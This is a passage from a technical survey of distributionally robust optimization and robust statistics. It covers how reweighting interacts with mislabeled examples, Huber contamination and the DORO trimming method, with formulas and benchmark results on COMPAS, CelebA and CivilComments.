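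Zhao and Thrampoulidis's explanation uses a simplified network with squared loss, in which the time to learn a distinction depends on how many examples support it. If the large classes are $R$ times the size of the small ones, ordinary training takes $\sqrt R$ times as long to learn the last distinction as the first. At $R=10$ that is 3.2 times as long. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size reduce this ratio to 1.13, and keep it at or below 1.41 for any $R$. Weighted and ordinary training reach the same end point. The analysis covers fitting the training data and leaves how test performance changes during training to future work.

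*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same pattern in a small retest with a deep network on CIFAR-10 photographs. Importance weights changed the predictions early in training, but after enough passes through the data, all the weighted models predicted the classes in similar proportions. A penalty on large parameters restored part of the weighting's effect.

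Many practical models also have too few trainable parameters to fit everything. Engineers often keep a large network frozen and retrain only its last layer on a modest dataset. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that class weights still work in this setting, but that the usual choice, the ratio of the class sizes, is too small. For squared loss and normally distributed features, the weight that equalizes the two classes' errors is

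$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\kappa}{2\pi-\kappa},$$

where $\pi$ is the minority's share and $\kappa$ is the number of parameters per example. With a 20% minority and one parameter for every five examples, the minority needs a weight of 7, although the class ratio is 4. Beyond two parameters for every five examples, no weight can equalize the errors. In this model the weights lose their power gradually, well before there are as many parameters as examples.

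### What happens to a mislabeled point

Suppose training on the earlier 100-point example continues until every loss is a thousandth of what it was. A Kullback-Leibler adversary at a fixed temperature of 1 then weights all the points almost equally, so the mislabeled point gets about 1% of the weight instead of 77%.

An adversary with a fixed radius behaves differently, because the weights it chooses depend only on the ratios between losses. The chi-square and CVaR adversaries would give the mislabeled point as much weight as before, but its loss has fallen from 6 to 0.006. In the settings that the theorems cover, the weight affects how fast the remaining loss disappears but not the final model.

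Robust training's heavy weighting of outliers therefore harms the model before it has fitted every training example. After that, a wrong label harms a robust model as much as an ordinary one, since both have memorized it. The robust model also protects the minority no better.

Early stopping and strong regularization keep DRO from producing the same model as ordinary training, but they preserve its sensitivity to outliers along with its benefits. A model that stops early has probably not yet fitted its mislabeled points, since they conflict with similar points that have the right label. A penalty strong enough for the example weights to affect the final model also prevents it from fitting every example, so outliers can keep a high loss, and the adversary can keep giving them extra weight, until the end of training. An engineer who uses either technique to get some protection from DRO should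 expect to deal with outliers as well.

### Large language models

Reweighting can change a model's results even when the model has far more parameters than training examples. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on 1,268 sentences from messages between patients and clinicians. The models labeled each sentence with the kinds of communication it contained, and the nine kinds served as the groups. Standard group DRO lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by an average of 1.9 points on the three smaller models.

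A modified version improved on ordinary fine-tuning at all four sizes. It smooths each group's loss over time, raises the weight only of groups that remain difficult, and caps the increase. Stronger regularization lowered the validation loss of all nine groups and narrowed the range across groups from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. Fine-tuning presumably ends long before the limit in which the group weights would stop having an effect.

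Pretraining is even further from that limit, since the model typically sees many more tokens (words or pieces of words) than it has parameters. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven tokens of general knowledge for each one of mathematics. Doubling the weight on the mathematics loss while keeping the same data raised the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 27.7 to 38.6. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 31.4 to 32.3.

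They then replaced the fixed weights with weights inversely proportional to the square root of each domain's current loss. On 240 billion tokens of knowledge, mathematics and code, this rule beat equal weights on all five benchmarks, by an average of 7.8 points. It gives more weight to domains with a lower loss, the opposite of what a DRO adversary does.

Li and colleagues motivate the rule with a model of label noise. In logistic regression with randomly flipped labels, more flips mean both a higher loss and noisier gradients, so a domain with a high loss should have less influence on each step. Their experiments do not show that DRO would have failed, because none of the fixed weights they tried favored the higher-loss domain. They also assume that a high loss comes from noise, but a domain could equally have a high loss because the model has not learned it yet.

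## Telling outliers from hard minorities

The loss alone is not enough to tell whether an example should get more weight, as in DRO, or less, as Li and colleagues assumed for whole domains.

### Three causes of a high loss

Even a good model can have a high loss on three kinds of example.

- **Mislabeled.** An annotator files a photograph of a landbird under "waterbird". If a good model is 99% sure of "landbird", its cross-entropy is 4.61. Extra weight teaches it the annotator's mistake.
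- **Valid but rare.** The label is right, but the model has seen few examples like it, such as waterbirds on land. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 40%, its loss is 0.92. Extra weight helps, because the model still has something to learn.
- **Inherently ambiguous.** The input does not determine the label. Suppose 60% of annotators would call a certain kind of comment toxic and 40% would call it harmless. The best possible model gives "toxic" a probability of 60%. Its loss is 0.51 on the comments labeled toxic and 0.92 on those labeled harmless, and no amount of training can lower the average of 0.67. Extra weight on the harmless labels only moves the prediction toward 50%.

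The rare waterbird and the ambiguous comment both have a loss of 0.92, so the adversary gives them the same weight. Neither is an outlier, unlike the mislabeled landbird.

### Two models of contamination

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the standard model of contaminated data in 1964. Each training example comes from the clean distribution $P$ with probability $1-\epsilon$, and otherwise from an arbitrary distribution $H$:

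$$P_{\text{train}}=(1-\epsilon)\,P+\epsilon\,H$$

As Blanchet and colleagues point out, this model lets an adversary add bad examples but not remove good ones. In the stronger, adaptive model, the adversary inspects the $n$ examples drawn from the clean distribution, then replaces up to $\epsilon n$ of them with arbitrary ones.

The difference matters for small groups. With $\epsilon=2\%$ in Huber's model, the share of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training data would fall only from 1.2% to about 1.18%. The adaptive adversary could replace all 56 of these images without using its full budget, and no training method could then learn anything about the group.

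Labeling errors do not always fit Huber's model. Random flips fit it if the rate is the same everywhere, since flipping 20% of the labels gives a mixture of 80% clean data and 20% data with every label wrong. But if annotators mislabel half of the waterbirds on land and nothing else, only 0.6% of the training images are wrong, yet correctly labeled waterbirds on land are half as common as they should be. Representing this data with Huber's model requires a contamination level of at least 50%, while the adaptive model requires only 0.6%.

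One cannot determine the contamination level from the data either. Zhai and colleagues note that a dataset that fits Huber's model at one level also fits it at every higher level, because one can always count some clean examples as contamination.

### One dataset, two stories

Suppose a company has 10,000 comments, each labeled "toxic" or "harmless". Annotators labeled every comment containing a certain insult as toxic, except for 200 from one online forum, which they labeled harmless. These 200 comments make up 2% of the data, and their labels conflict with those of the other comments containing the insult.

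The 200 labels could be errors, because the annotator who handled the forum misread the instructions. They could also be right, because the forum's members use the word as a term of affection. The 10,000 comments and their labels are the same in both cases, so any given model has the same losses in both. A method that computes its weights from losses must therefore treat the two cases alike, as must any other method that uses only the training set.

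Suppose the model can recognize the forum's comments and could learn either rule for them. The classifier will get every such comment wrong if the company ignores the 200 labels when they are right, or upweights them when they are errors. Either mistake lowers average accuracy by two points.

More data from the same source would not help, since a million comments would contain 20,000 contradictory ones and both explanations would still fit. The company needs outside knowledge, such as a record of who labeled what. It could also ask someone else to relabel 20 of the 200 comments. But a second annotator from outside the forum might misunderstand the word too, and the company would then replace correct labels with wrong ones.

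This ambiguity can do more damage when the contamination level is high relative to the size of the groups one wants to protect. If 2% of the data are errors and the smallest group of interest makes up 20%, at most a tenth of that group can be errors. If the group makes up only 2%, all of it could be errors. Zhai and colleagues say that their trimming method, the subject of the next section, is both fair and robust to outliers, a combination that Hashimoto and colleagues had left as an open question. However, the method's guarantee weakens as the contamination level grows relative to the smallest group.

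Average performance is much easier to guarantee. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, call a distribution resilient if deleting any fraction $\epsilon$ of it moves its mean by at most some small amount $\rho$. If two resilient distributions differ in at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of their probability, deleting the right fraction $\epsilon$ from each leaves the same remainder, whose mean is within $\rho$ of both original means. The two means are therefore at most $2\rho$ apart, so mistaking one distribution for the other changes the estimated mean by at most that much.

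For the zero-one loss, deleting 2% of the data can change the error rate by only about two percentage points, so any distribution is resilient in this sense. Which account of the forum is true therefore makes little difference to a classifier's average error, but it changes the error on the forum's comments by 100 points. Robust training is meant to protect groups like this one.

### Who moves first

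Blanchet and colleagues trace the contrast between DRO's pessimism and the optimism of robust statistics to the order of events. They list three ways in which the data a model learns from can differ from the data it meets later:

- The sample may be too small to represent its source.
- The population may change after training.
- Errors may have corrupted the data during collection.

They count the first two as post-decision problems because the mismatch appears when someone uses the model. Corruption is a pre-decision problem because it happens before training starts.

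In DRO the engineer chooses a model, and an adversary then picks the worst distribution for it. The adversary has the last move, so the engineer has reason to be pessimistic. In robust statistics the adversary corrupts the data first, so the engineer has the last move and can minimize the loss over both the model and the possible clean distributions:

$$\min_\theta\;\min_{Q\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta)]$$

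Here $\mathcal R$ is the set of distributions that the data might have come from before the corruption.

In Huber's model, $\mathcal R$ is the CVaR set with $\alpha=1-\epsilon$, because removing a contaminated part of size $\epsilon$ and rescaling the rest can raise an example's weight to at most $1/(1-\epsilon)$. The optimist and the pessimist therefore search the same set, the optimist for the lowest average loss and the pessimist for the highest.

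The earlier set of 100 training points (one mislabeled, nine from a minority and 90 easy) has an average loss of 0.195. With $\epsilon=1\%$, the optimist drops the mislabeled point, and the risk falls to 0.136. With $\epsilon=5\%$, it also drops four of the nine minority points, and the risk falls to 0.10. The pessimist drops five easy points at the same $\epsilon$, and the risk rises to 0.203.

Optimism also leads to some classical robust estimators. Blanchet and colleagues describe a result by Jiang and Xie for estimating a typical value $\theta$ from $n$ measurements $\xi_i$ with a weighted squared error. If the weights may take any positive values whose reciprocals add up to $n^2$, the most favorable weight is inversely proportional to the distance $|\theta-\xi_i|$. Each weighted squared distance is then proportional to the plain distance, so the estimate is the median, which minimizes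 the total distance. For the earlier measurements, nine equal to 10 and one equal to 20, the median is 10, while ordinary training gave 11 and CVaR training gave 15.

The order of moves explains why an engineer may be optimistic about corrupted data, but it does not guarantee that optimism will work. The review by Blanchet and colleagues includes a theorem in which an optimistic estimator of a mean attains the best possible accuracy, assuming that the clean data have no heavy tails and that the candidate distributions are restricted to resilient ones. To rely on this result, the engineer must already know that the clean data contain no small cluster of extreme values.

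Many projects also face both problems at once. The 200 forum labels might be past errors or come from a group that will be larger next year. The order of moves gives the right way to treat each case, but the engineer still has to decide which case applies.

### Confidence sets

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, try to reconcile the two approaches without relying on optimism. They object that the optimistic formulation is the opposite of a robust one, and that its supporters justify it by its resemblance to known procedures rather than deriving it from first principles.

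They ask instead for the smallest set of distributions that is nearly certain to contain the clean one. An adversary moves up to a fraction $\alpha$ of the clean distribution's probability anywhere it likes, and the data are a random sample from the result. (This $\alpha$ is a contamination level, not the CVaR fraction.) The smallest set then has two layers:

$$\mathcal S=\{P:\ \text{some } Q \text{ satisfies } \mathrm{KL}(\hat P_n,Q)\le r \text{ and } \mathrm{TV}(Q,P)\le\alpha\}$$

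The Kullback-Leibler layer allows for the randomness of a finite sample $\hat P_n$, and the total variation layer allows for the corruption. The probability that the set excludes the clean distribution shrinks faster than about $e^{-rn}$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence here has the data as its first argument, the reverse of the order used so far, so the set can include distributions that put probability on points outside the data.

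This set is the smallest possible, but it still contains distributions that put a share $\alpha$ of their probability on any single point, however strange. Even without corruption, that share can be $1-e^{-r}$. With 1,000 examples and $r=0.005$, for which $e^{-rn}$ is 0.7%, this is 0.5%. The worst-case loss over the set is infinite if the loss has no upper limit, as with cross-entropy, and even with a bounded loss the worst case gives extra weight to high-loss examples.

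Chan and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the lack of assumptions about the clean data. If the clean distribution can be anything, a strange point may be a genuine observation, and no method can justify removing it. Assumptions make outliers easier to identify. For example, if the clean data are known to be normal with a standard deviation of 1, a measurement ten standard deviations from all the others is almost certainly an error. One can then keep only the normal distributions in the uncertainty set, which excludes those with isolated extreme points.

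When the clean distribution has a known shape but an unknown position, the DRO set can be restricted to distributions of that shape. The restricted set is provably never wider than a confidence interval based on Huber's 1964 estimator, and in the worst case the two are equally wide. In this setting, pessimism does not require giving outliers more weight, as long as it covers only plausible distributions.

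This supports the conclusion from the forum example, since the known shape serves as the outside knowledge. But it offers little direct help to someone training an image classifier, because photographs and their labels do not follow any simple family of distributions. The analysis also targets the clean distribution behind the training data, so it does not protect against later changes in the population.

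### Removing and adding outliers on COMPAS

In 2021, Zhai and colleagues tested whether outliers cause the failures of robust training, using the COMPAS reoffending dataset, which has 5,049 training examples. The table shows how far the robust methods fell behind ERM when the researchers picked the best point in training for each method.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
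| ERM | 69.3% | 68.8% |
| CVaR | 68.5% | 68.2% |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.9% | 67.3% |

The gaps are small, but with the fluctuations described earlier, an engineer who stopped at an arbitrary moment could do much worse.

To find out whether outliers were responsible, the researchers trained a network with ERM, removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and repeated this with a new network each time. After five rounds, 4,049 examples remained of the original 5,049. On these, both robust methods became stable, and according to *Contextures* they also did better than ERM. The researchers then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random. ERM got only slightly worse, but the robust methods lost accuracy and became unstable again.

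The removal step shows that the high-loss examples caused the trouble, but not that they were outliers. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove valid examples and keep some outliers. On COMPAS it probably removed many valid ones. ERM is wrong about 31% of the people in the test set, most likely because two people with similar records can behave differently. If its error rate on the training data was similar, it got about 1,550 training examples wrong. The procedure removed 1,000 examples, nearly two thirds of that number. A few of the removed examples may have had wrong labels, for instance because someone reoffended without getting caught, but many others were probably people whose behavior was hard to predict.

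The filter also removes the examples that most contradict an ERM model's predictions, so a robust model trained on the rest is likely to differ less from an ERM model. The removal did not harm the four demographic groups, since worst-group accuracy on the unfiltered test set rose, but it could have harmed smaller groups that nobody measured.

In his thesis, Zhai raises the objection that high-loss examples need not be outliers, and he answers it with the label flips. This experiment is cleaner because the researchers know exactly which kind of error they added, but it shows only that wrong labels can produce these symptoms. Hard valid examples might produce them too. To identify the cause in the original data, researchers would have to check the removed examples against another source, such as the court records.

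Flipping 20% of the labels is also a severe test. CVaR's weight limit allows mislabeled examples that make up a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data to receive up to $\epsilon/\alpha$ of the total weight, so when $\alpha$ is 20% or less, the flipped examples can receive all of it.

### Upweighting that survived label noise

A more recent experiment seems to contradict these results. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use CVaR training to measure a classifier's uncertainty. Their method, CreDRO, trains several networks with different degrees of pessimism and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. In each batch of 128 images, the most pessimistic network learns only from the 64 with the highest loss. The others use larger shares, and the least pessimistic uses the whole batch, as in ordinary training.

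The main test was whether the uncertainty scores could separate CIFAR-10 photographs from other kinds of images. AUROC measures this as the chance that a random image of another kind gets a higher uncertainty score than a random CIFAR-10 image. The researchers flipped 10% or 20% of the training labels and compared CreDRO with an ensemble of ordinarily trained networks that differ only in their random starting points.

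| Flipped labels | House numbers: CreDRO | House numbers: ordinary ensemble | CIFAR-100: CreDRO | CIFAR-100: ordinary ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 | 93.8 | 91.4 | 90.4 |
| 10% | 92.2 | 87.4 | 87.1 | 86.2 |
| 20% | 88.9 | 83.7 | 83.6 | 81.7 |

Noise hurt both methods, but CreDRO still performed better. Wang and colleagues explain this by arguing that mislabeled examples have erratic losses that change from one round of training to the next, while examples from an underrepresented group have consistently high losses. If so, the selection should favor the group, and mislabeled examples should rarely dominate the selection for long.

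One reason to doubt this explanation is that a confident model also has a consistently high loss on a mislabeled image until it memorizes the wrong label. The experiment also cannot show that the selection prefers minorities, because CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class and no designated minority groups. Since the researchers flipped the labels themselves, they could test the explanation directly by counting the mislabeled images in the selected part of each batch.

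The limit on the weights is a simpler explanation for why the noise did so little harm. Learning from the worst half of a batch corresponds to CVaR with $\alpha=0.5$, where no weight can exceed 2. With 20% wrong labels, at most 40% of the total weight can fall on them. In an ensemble of five networks with limits of 2, 1.6, 1.33, 1.14 and 1, wrong labels get at most 28% of the weight on average. CVaR with $\alpha=0.1$, which protects groups as small as 10% of the data, could put all the weight on wrong labels. CreDRO avoids this by giving up most of that protection, since CVaR with $\alpha=0.5$ guarantees a low loss only for groups that make up at least half of the data.

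The accuracy of the individual networks on correctly labeled test images gives a more direct comparison. The last column comes from a control that raised the weight of randomly chosen images instead of those with the highest loss.

| Share of each batch used | Largest weight | Accuracy, 10% noise | Accuracy, 20% noise | Accuracy, 20% noise, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 90.4% | 85.4% | 81.3% |
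| 62.5% | 1.6 | 90.4% | 85.0% | 81.6% |
| 75% | 1.33 | 90.5% | 85.1% | 82.7% |
| 87.5% | 1.14 | 90.1% | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| 100% | 1 | 90.2% | 83.8% | 84.1% |

With 10% noise, the selection made almost no difference. With 20%, the most pessimistic network was 1.6 points more accurate than the ordinarily trained one. The cap on the weights can explain why upweighting did not hurt, but not why it helped. Wang and colleagues' explanation may account for part of this gain, though the experiment does not isolate its effect. The random control is a weak baseline, because choosing images at random lowered accuracy by up to 2.8 points compared with using the whole batch.

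CreDRO's lead over other ensembles in the detection scores may be partly due to something other than robust training. In ensembles of 20 trained without label noise, the ordinary networks had an average accuracy of 94.3% and the CreDRO networks 95.4%. The researchers attribute the difference to robust training. But the last CreDRO network uses the whole batch, so it has no robust training, and its accuracy was 95.6%. Something else must have differed between the two setups.

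The two experiments are therefore compatible. Zhai and colleagues found that label noise can ruin robust training on a small dataset whose outcomes are hard to predict. Wang and colleagues found that a mild form of CVaR tolerates random noise on images that a network can classify well. Their results do not show that upweighting remains safe when the weights are large enough to protect a small minority.

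### Weights that follow a pattern

Another way to separate groups from scattered errors is to restrict the adversary to patterns that a model can recognize. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) developed such a method, ARL, in *Fairness Without Demographics Through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*. It is meant for cases where privacy rules or regulation prevent engineers from collecting attributes such as race and sex.

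In ARL the adversary is a trained model that takes an example's input and label and produces a score between 0 and 1, which determines the example's weight. The learner and the adversary take turns, with the learner reducing the weighted loss and the adversary increasing it. The adversary has to find a region of the data that its model can represent and where the learner does badly, so it cannot single out an example just because its loss is high. Lahoti and colleagues note that the complexity of the adversary's model controls how fine these regions can be.

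The 100 training points show why this can help. Suppose the nine minority points share a recognizable feature, and the mislabeled point looks like the 90 easy ones. An adversary that can use only this feature must give the mislabeled point the same weight as each easy point, and the average loss of these 91 points is 0.115. With Kullback-Leibler weights at a temperature of 1, the minority's share of the weight rises from 9% to 19%, and the mislabeled point's share stays at about 1%. When the adversary could weight each point separately, the minority got 5% of the weight and the mislabeled point got 77%.

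Lahoti and colleagues reported in 2020 that their method improved the AUC of the worst-off protected group on several datasets and beat the alternatives of the time. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so these gains do not directly establish better worst-group accuracy.

The protection against wrong labels depends on keeping the adversary simple. The adversary receives both the input and the label, so a flexible one could learn to recognize mislabeled images, such as landbirds labeled "waterbird". A linear adversary that only adds separate contributions from the input and the label cannot do this, because a mismatch depends on the combination of the two.

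Wang and colleagues present CreDRO as a form of adversarially reweighted learning (ARL). However, its adversary takes the examples with the highest loss in each batch, without the safeguard of a model like the one ARL's adversary uses. Their argument that minorities stand out through consistent patterns therefore fits ARL better than CreDRO.

The method also assumes that errors are scattered and that neglected groups are recognizable. It does not protect a group that has no recognizable feature. If errors follow a pattern, the adversary will learn it. In the forum example, all 200 contradictory comments come from the same forum, so an adversary that can identify it would raise their weight whether the labels are right or wrong.

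## Trimming the highest losses before reweighting

An engineer who suspects that the data contain both errors and a neglected minority can combine the optimistic and pessimistic approaches from the previous section. The optimistic step discards the examples with the highest losses, and the pessimistic step then reweights the rest. Zhai and colleagues built the training method DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization) on this idea in 2021.

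### The DORO risk

Suppose a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training distribution consists of outliers, as in Huber's model. Nobody knows which examples they are, so the clean data could be any distribution $P'$ that remains after removing that fraction. The DORO risk is the smallest worst-case risk among these candidates:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{DORO}}(\theta)=\min_{P'}\;\max_{Q:\,D_f(Q\|P')\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_{\text{train}}=(1-\epsilon)P'+\epsilon H'\;\text{ for some } H'$$

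The inner maximum is the usual worst-case risk, except that the uncertainty set is centered on $P'$ instead of the training data.

Dropping the fraction $\epsilon$ of the data with the highest losses attains the outer minimum. For any loss level, this leaves the smallest possible share of the data above it, so the highest risk the adversary can reach is also as small as possible. Zhai and colleagues prove this for a family of f-divergences that includes chi-square and has CVaR as a limiting case. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) adds a similar filter to a Bayesian form of DRO to screen out poorly fitting observations during training.

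### One training step

DORO trims every batch. With the settings that worked best for CVaR on the CelebA photographs (batches of 400, $\epsilon=0.005$ and $\alpha=0.2$), a training step goes as follows.

1. Compute the losses of the 400 images and sort them.
2. Drop the highest $\lfloor\epsilon n\rfloor$ losses, here two.
3. Search for the threshold $\eta$ that minimizes the following expression over the $n'=398$ remaining images:

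$$F(\theta,\eta)=c\left(\frac1{n'}\sum_{i\ \text{kept}}(\ell_i-\eta)_+^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}+\eta$$

4. Hold $\eta$ fixed and take one gradient step on $F$.

For CVaR, $p=1$ and $c=1/\alpha$. For chi-square, $p=2$ and $c=\sqrt{1+(1/\alpha-1)^2}$. With CVaR, the model learns from about 80 images in each step, ranked roughly 3rd to 82nd by loss. The two images with the highest losses and the 318 with the lowest do not affect that update.

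The model can still learn from a dropped image if it appears in a later batch and either its loss has fallen or two other images in that batch have higher losses. The earlier removal experiment on COMPAS deleted examples permanently and trained a new network after each round of deletions. DORO needs no retraining, so it also works when data arrive in a stream.

Trimming each batch separately is imprecise. If 0.5% of the images are outliers, a batch of 400 contains two on average, but about a third of batches contain three or more and about two fifths contain fewer than two. Even with a perfect ranking, trimming would therefore miss some outliers and discard some valid images. The cap in CVaR limits the harm, since no remaining outlier can get more than 1.3% of the batch's weight here. Rounding also matters in smaller batches. With 128 examples and $\epsilon=0.01$, the method drops one example,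 or 0.8%.

### How much to trim

The 100 training points from earlier consist of one mislabeled point with a loss of 6, nine minority points with a loss of 1 and 90 easy points with a loss of 0.05. Here is the effect of trimming before applying CVaR with $\alpha=0.05$.

| $\epsilon$ | Trimmed points | Weight on the mislabeled point | Weight on the minority | Weight on the easy points | DORO risk |
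|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.00 |
| 1% | The mislabeled one | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 5% | Also four from the minority | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 8% | Also seven from the minority | 0% | 43% | 57% | 0.46 |
| 10% | Also all nine from the minority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.05 |

Trimming 1% achieves what the engineer wants, and it also works for the other two adversaries at the radii used earlier. The minority makes up one eleventh of the remaining 99 points, and both the chi-square set with $\delta=19$ and the Kullback-Leibler set with radius 3.03 are large enough for the adversary to put all its weight on a group of that size.

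Trimming 10% leaves the minority worse off than ordinary training, which gives it 9% of the weight. The DORO risk is only 0.05 even though the model still misclassifies all nine minority points, and nothing in the objective would push the model to improve on them.

Trimming can increase the error if the removed values are real, as the regression example shows. With nine measurements of 10 and one of 20, CVaR training with $\alpha=0.2$ predicted 15. Trimming 10% first removes the 20, and the prediction becomes 10, which is correct if the 20 was a typing error. But if 20 is a real value that makes up half of future measurements, predicting 10 gives a mean squared error of 50, compared with 41 for ordinary training and 25 for CVaR without trimming.

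With CVaR, trimming means averaging only the losses ranked $a+1$ through $b$, counting from the highest. Loss functions of this form predate DORO under the name "sum of ranked range". The sum over these ranks is the sum of the $b$ highest losses minus the sum of the $a$ highest. For a linear model with a convex loss, both sums of highest losses are convex in the parameters, but their difference usually is not. Trimming therefore makes training harder even where ordinary and robust training are easy.

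### Guarantees for the trimmed objective

The main theorem by Zhai and colleagues compares the model that minimizes the DORO risk on contaminated data with the best robust model one could have trained on clean data. It requires that outliers make up at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data and that the clean losses not have too heavy a tail. The second condition takes the form of a bound on a high moment:

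$$\sigma_{2k}=\big(\mathbb E_P[\ell^{2k}]\big)^{1/(2k)}<\infty$$

For $k=1$ this is the root-mean-square loss, and as $k$ grows it approaches the largest loss. Write $\hat\theta$ for the DORO solution and $P$ for the clean distribution. For CVaR, the proof gives

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat\theta;P)\;\le\;\min_\theta\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta;P)+g,\qquad g=\frac{2k}{2k-1}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{2k}}{\alpha}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\right)^{1-\frac1{2k}}.$$

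The argument has three steps.

1. The clean distribution is one of the candidates for $P'$. For every model, the DORO risk is therefore at most the CVaR on clean data.
2. Every candidate $P'$ differs from $P$ in at most a fraction $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$ of its probability, because both result from removing $\epsilon$ from the same data. With a bounded moment, such a small difference can change the CVaR by at most $g$. The CVaR of $\hat\theta$ on clean data is therefore at most its DORO risk plus $g$.
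3. Since $\hat\theta$ has the lowest DORO risk, that risk is no higher than the DORO risk of any other model, which by the first step is at most the other model's CVaR on clean data.

The gap $g$ shrinks like $\epsilon^{1-1/(2k)}$. With $\alpha=0.1$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\sigma_{2k}=1$, the gap is 2.0 for $k=1$ and 0.42 for $k=2$, and it approaches 0.10 for a loss that never exceeds 1.

For chi-square, the theorem requires $k>1$, and the gap shrinks only as $\epsilon^{1/2-1/(2k)}$. With $k=2$, reducing the contamination level by a factor of 16 halves the chi-square gap but divides the CVaR gap by eight. This difference has the same cause as the square root in the closed form for the zero-one loss. A chi-square adversary has no fixed cap on its weights, so a small fraction of bad examples can raise the chi-square risk far out of proportion to their number.

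No method can improve on these rates. The proof uses two classifiers, C and D. For the numbers above with $k=1$, C has a loss of 10 on 1% of the data and zero on the rest, while D has a loss of 0.5 everywhere.

| Status of the 1% | CVaR of C on clean data | CVaR of D on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Valid examples | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Outliers | 0 | 0.5 |

Both cases produce identical training data, so any learner picks the same classifier in both, and its loss is 0.5 too high in one of them. The lower bound of 0.5 and the upper bound of 2.0 differ by a factor of four, but both scale the same way with $\epsilon$.

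### The bound on the worst group

Without outliers, CVaR is an upper bound on the loss of the worst-off group. Zhai and colleagues prove a weaker version for contaminated data. If $\alpha$ is the share of the smallest group and $\sigma$ bounds the root-mean-square loss of every model, then

$$\text{worst group's loss}\;\le\;\max\left\{3\,\mathcal R_{\text{DORO}}(\theta),\;\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}\right\}.$$

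However low the DORO risk gets, the theorem's bound on the worst-group loss cannot fall below its second term. With $\alpha=0.1$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\sigma=1$, that term is 3.0. A two-class model that always gives both labels a probability of one half has a loss of only 0.69, so the bound is uninformative at these values.

The floor would fall to 0.69 only if the contamination level were 0.05%, or about one outlier in 1,900 examples. For a group with a 1% share, the level would have to be a hundred times lower than that. An intermediate step of the proof gives a slightly better bound, the DORO risk plus two thirds of the floor. This bound is never worse than the theorem's, but at these values it still adds 2.0 to the DORO risk.

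The theorem's guarantee degrades as $\sqrt\epsilon/\alpha$ grows, so it is weakest when groups are small and there are many outliers. The theorem does not explain the accuracy that the method reaches in practice.

### Accuracy on three datasets

In 2021, Zhai and colleagues compared five methods on COMPAS and two much larger datasets, CelebA and CivilComments-Wilds. They trained a standard image network to recognize blond hair in CelebA, which has 162,770 training photographs, and the language model BERT to recognize toxic comments in CivilComments-Wilds, which has 269,038 online comments.

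CelebA has 16 overlapping groups, formed by combining hair color with eight labels such as male, old or wavy-haired. CivilComments also has 16 groups, based on whether a comment is toxic and which identities it mentions. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with 95% confidence intervals over ten runs (five for CivilComments).

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
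| ERM | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 63.9 ± 4.4 |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |
| Chi-square | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 65.6 ± 1.5 |
| Chi-square with trimming | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 67.2 ± 2.5 |

Trimming raised the worst-group accuracy of both robust methods on all three datasets, but several of the gains are uncertain. On CivilComments, the intervals with and without trimming overlap for both methods. On CelebA, they overlap for chi-square, where the gain is half a point, and nearly overlap for CVaR.

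On COMPAS the intervals are clearly separate, but trimming put the robust methods only 0.3 to 0.4 points ahead of ERM. The researchers used the same held-out 30% of the data, about 2,160 people, for both validation and testing. Choosing the settings and the stopping point on the same people used for the final score could produce an advantage that small.

The clearest result is for CVaR on CelebA, where trimming raised average accuracy from 82.8% to 92.9%. This closed most of the gap to ERM (95.0%) and still helped the worst group. With $\alpha=0.2$ in both cases, dropping two images out of every 400 raised CVaR's worst-group accuracy from 49.9%, which was below ERM's, to 72.2%. The researchers do not explain why dropping so few images had such a large effect.

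Trimming also made training steadier. The next table gives the standard deviation of CelebA test accuracy across epochs, in percentage points. The trimmed versions used $\epsilon=0.01$.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| CVaR | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| CVaR with trimming | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| Chi-square | 8.9 | 19.1 |
| Chi-square with trimming | 1.6 | 13.0 |

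Even with trimming, worst-group accuracy fluctuated 1.5 to 2 times as much as with ERM, so it is important to stop training at the right moment.

### Choosing the model without group labels

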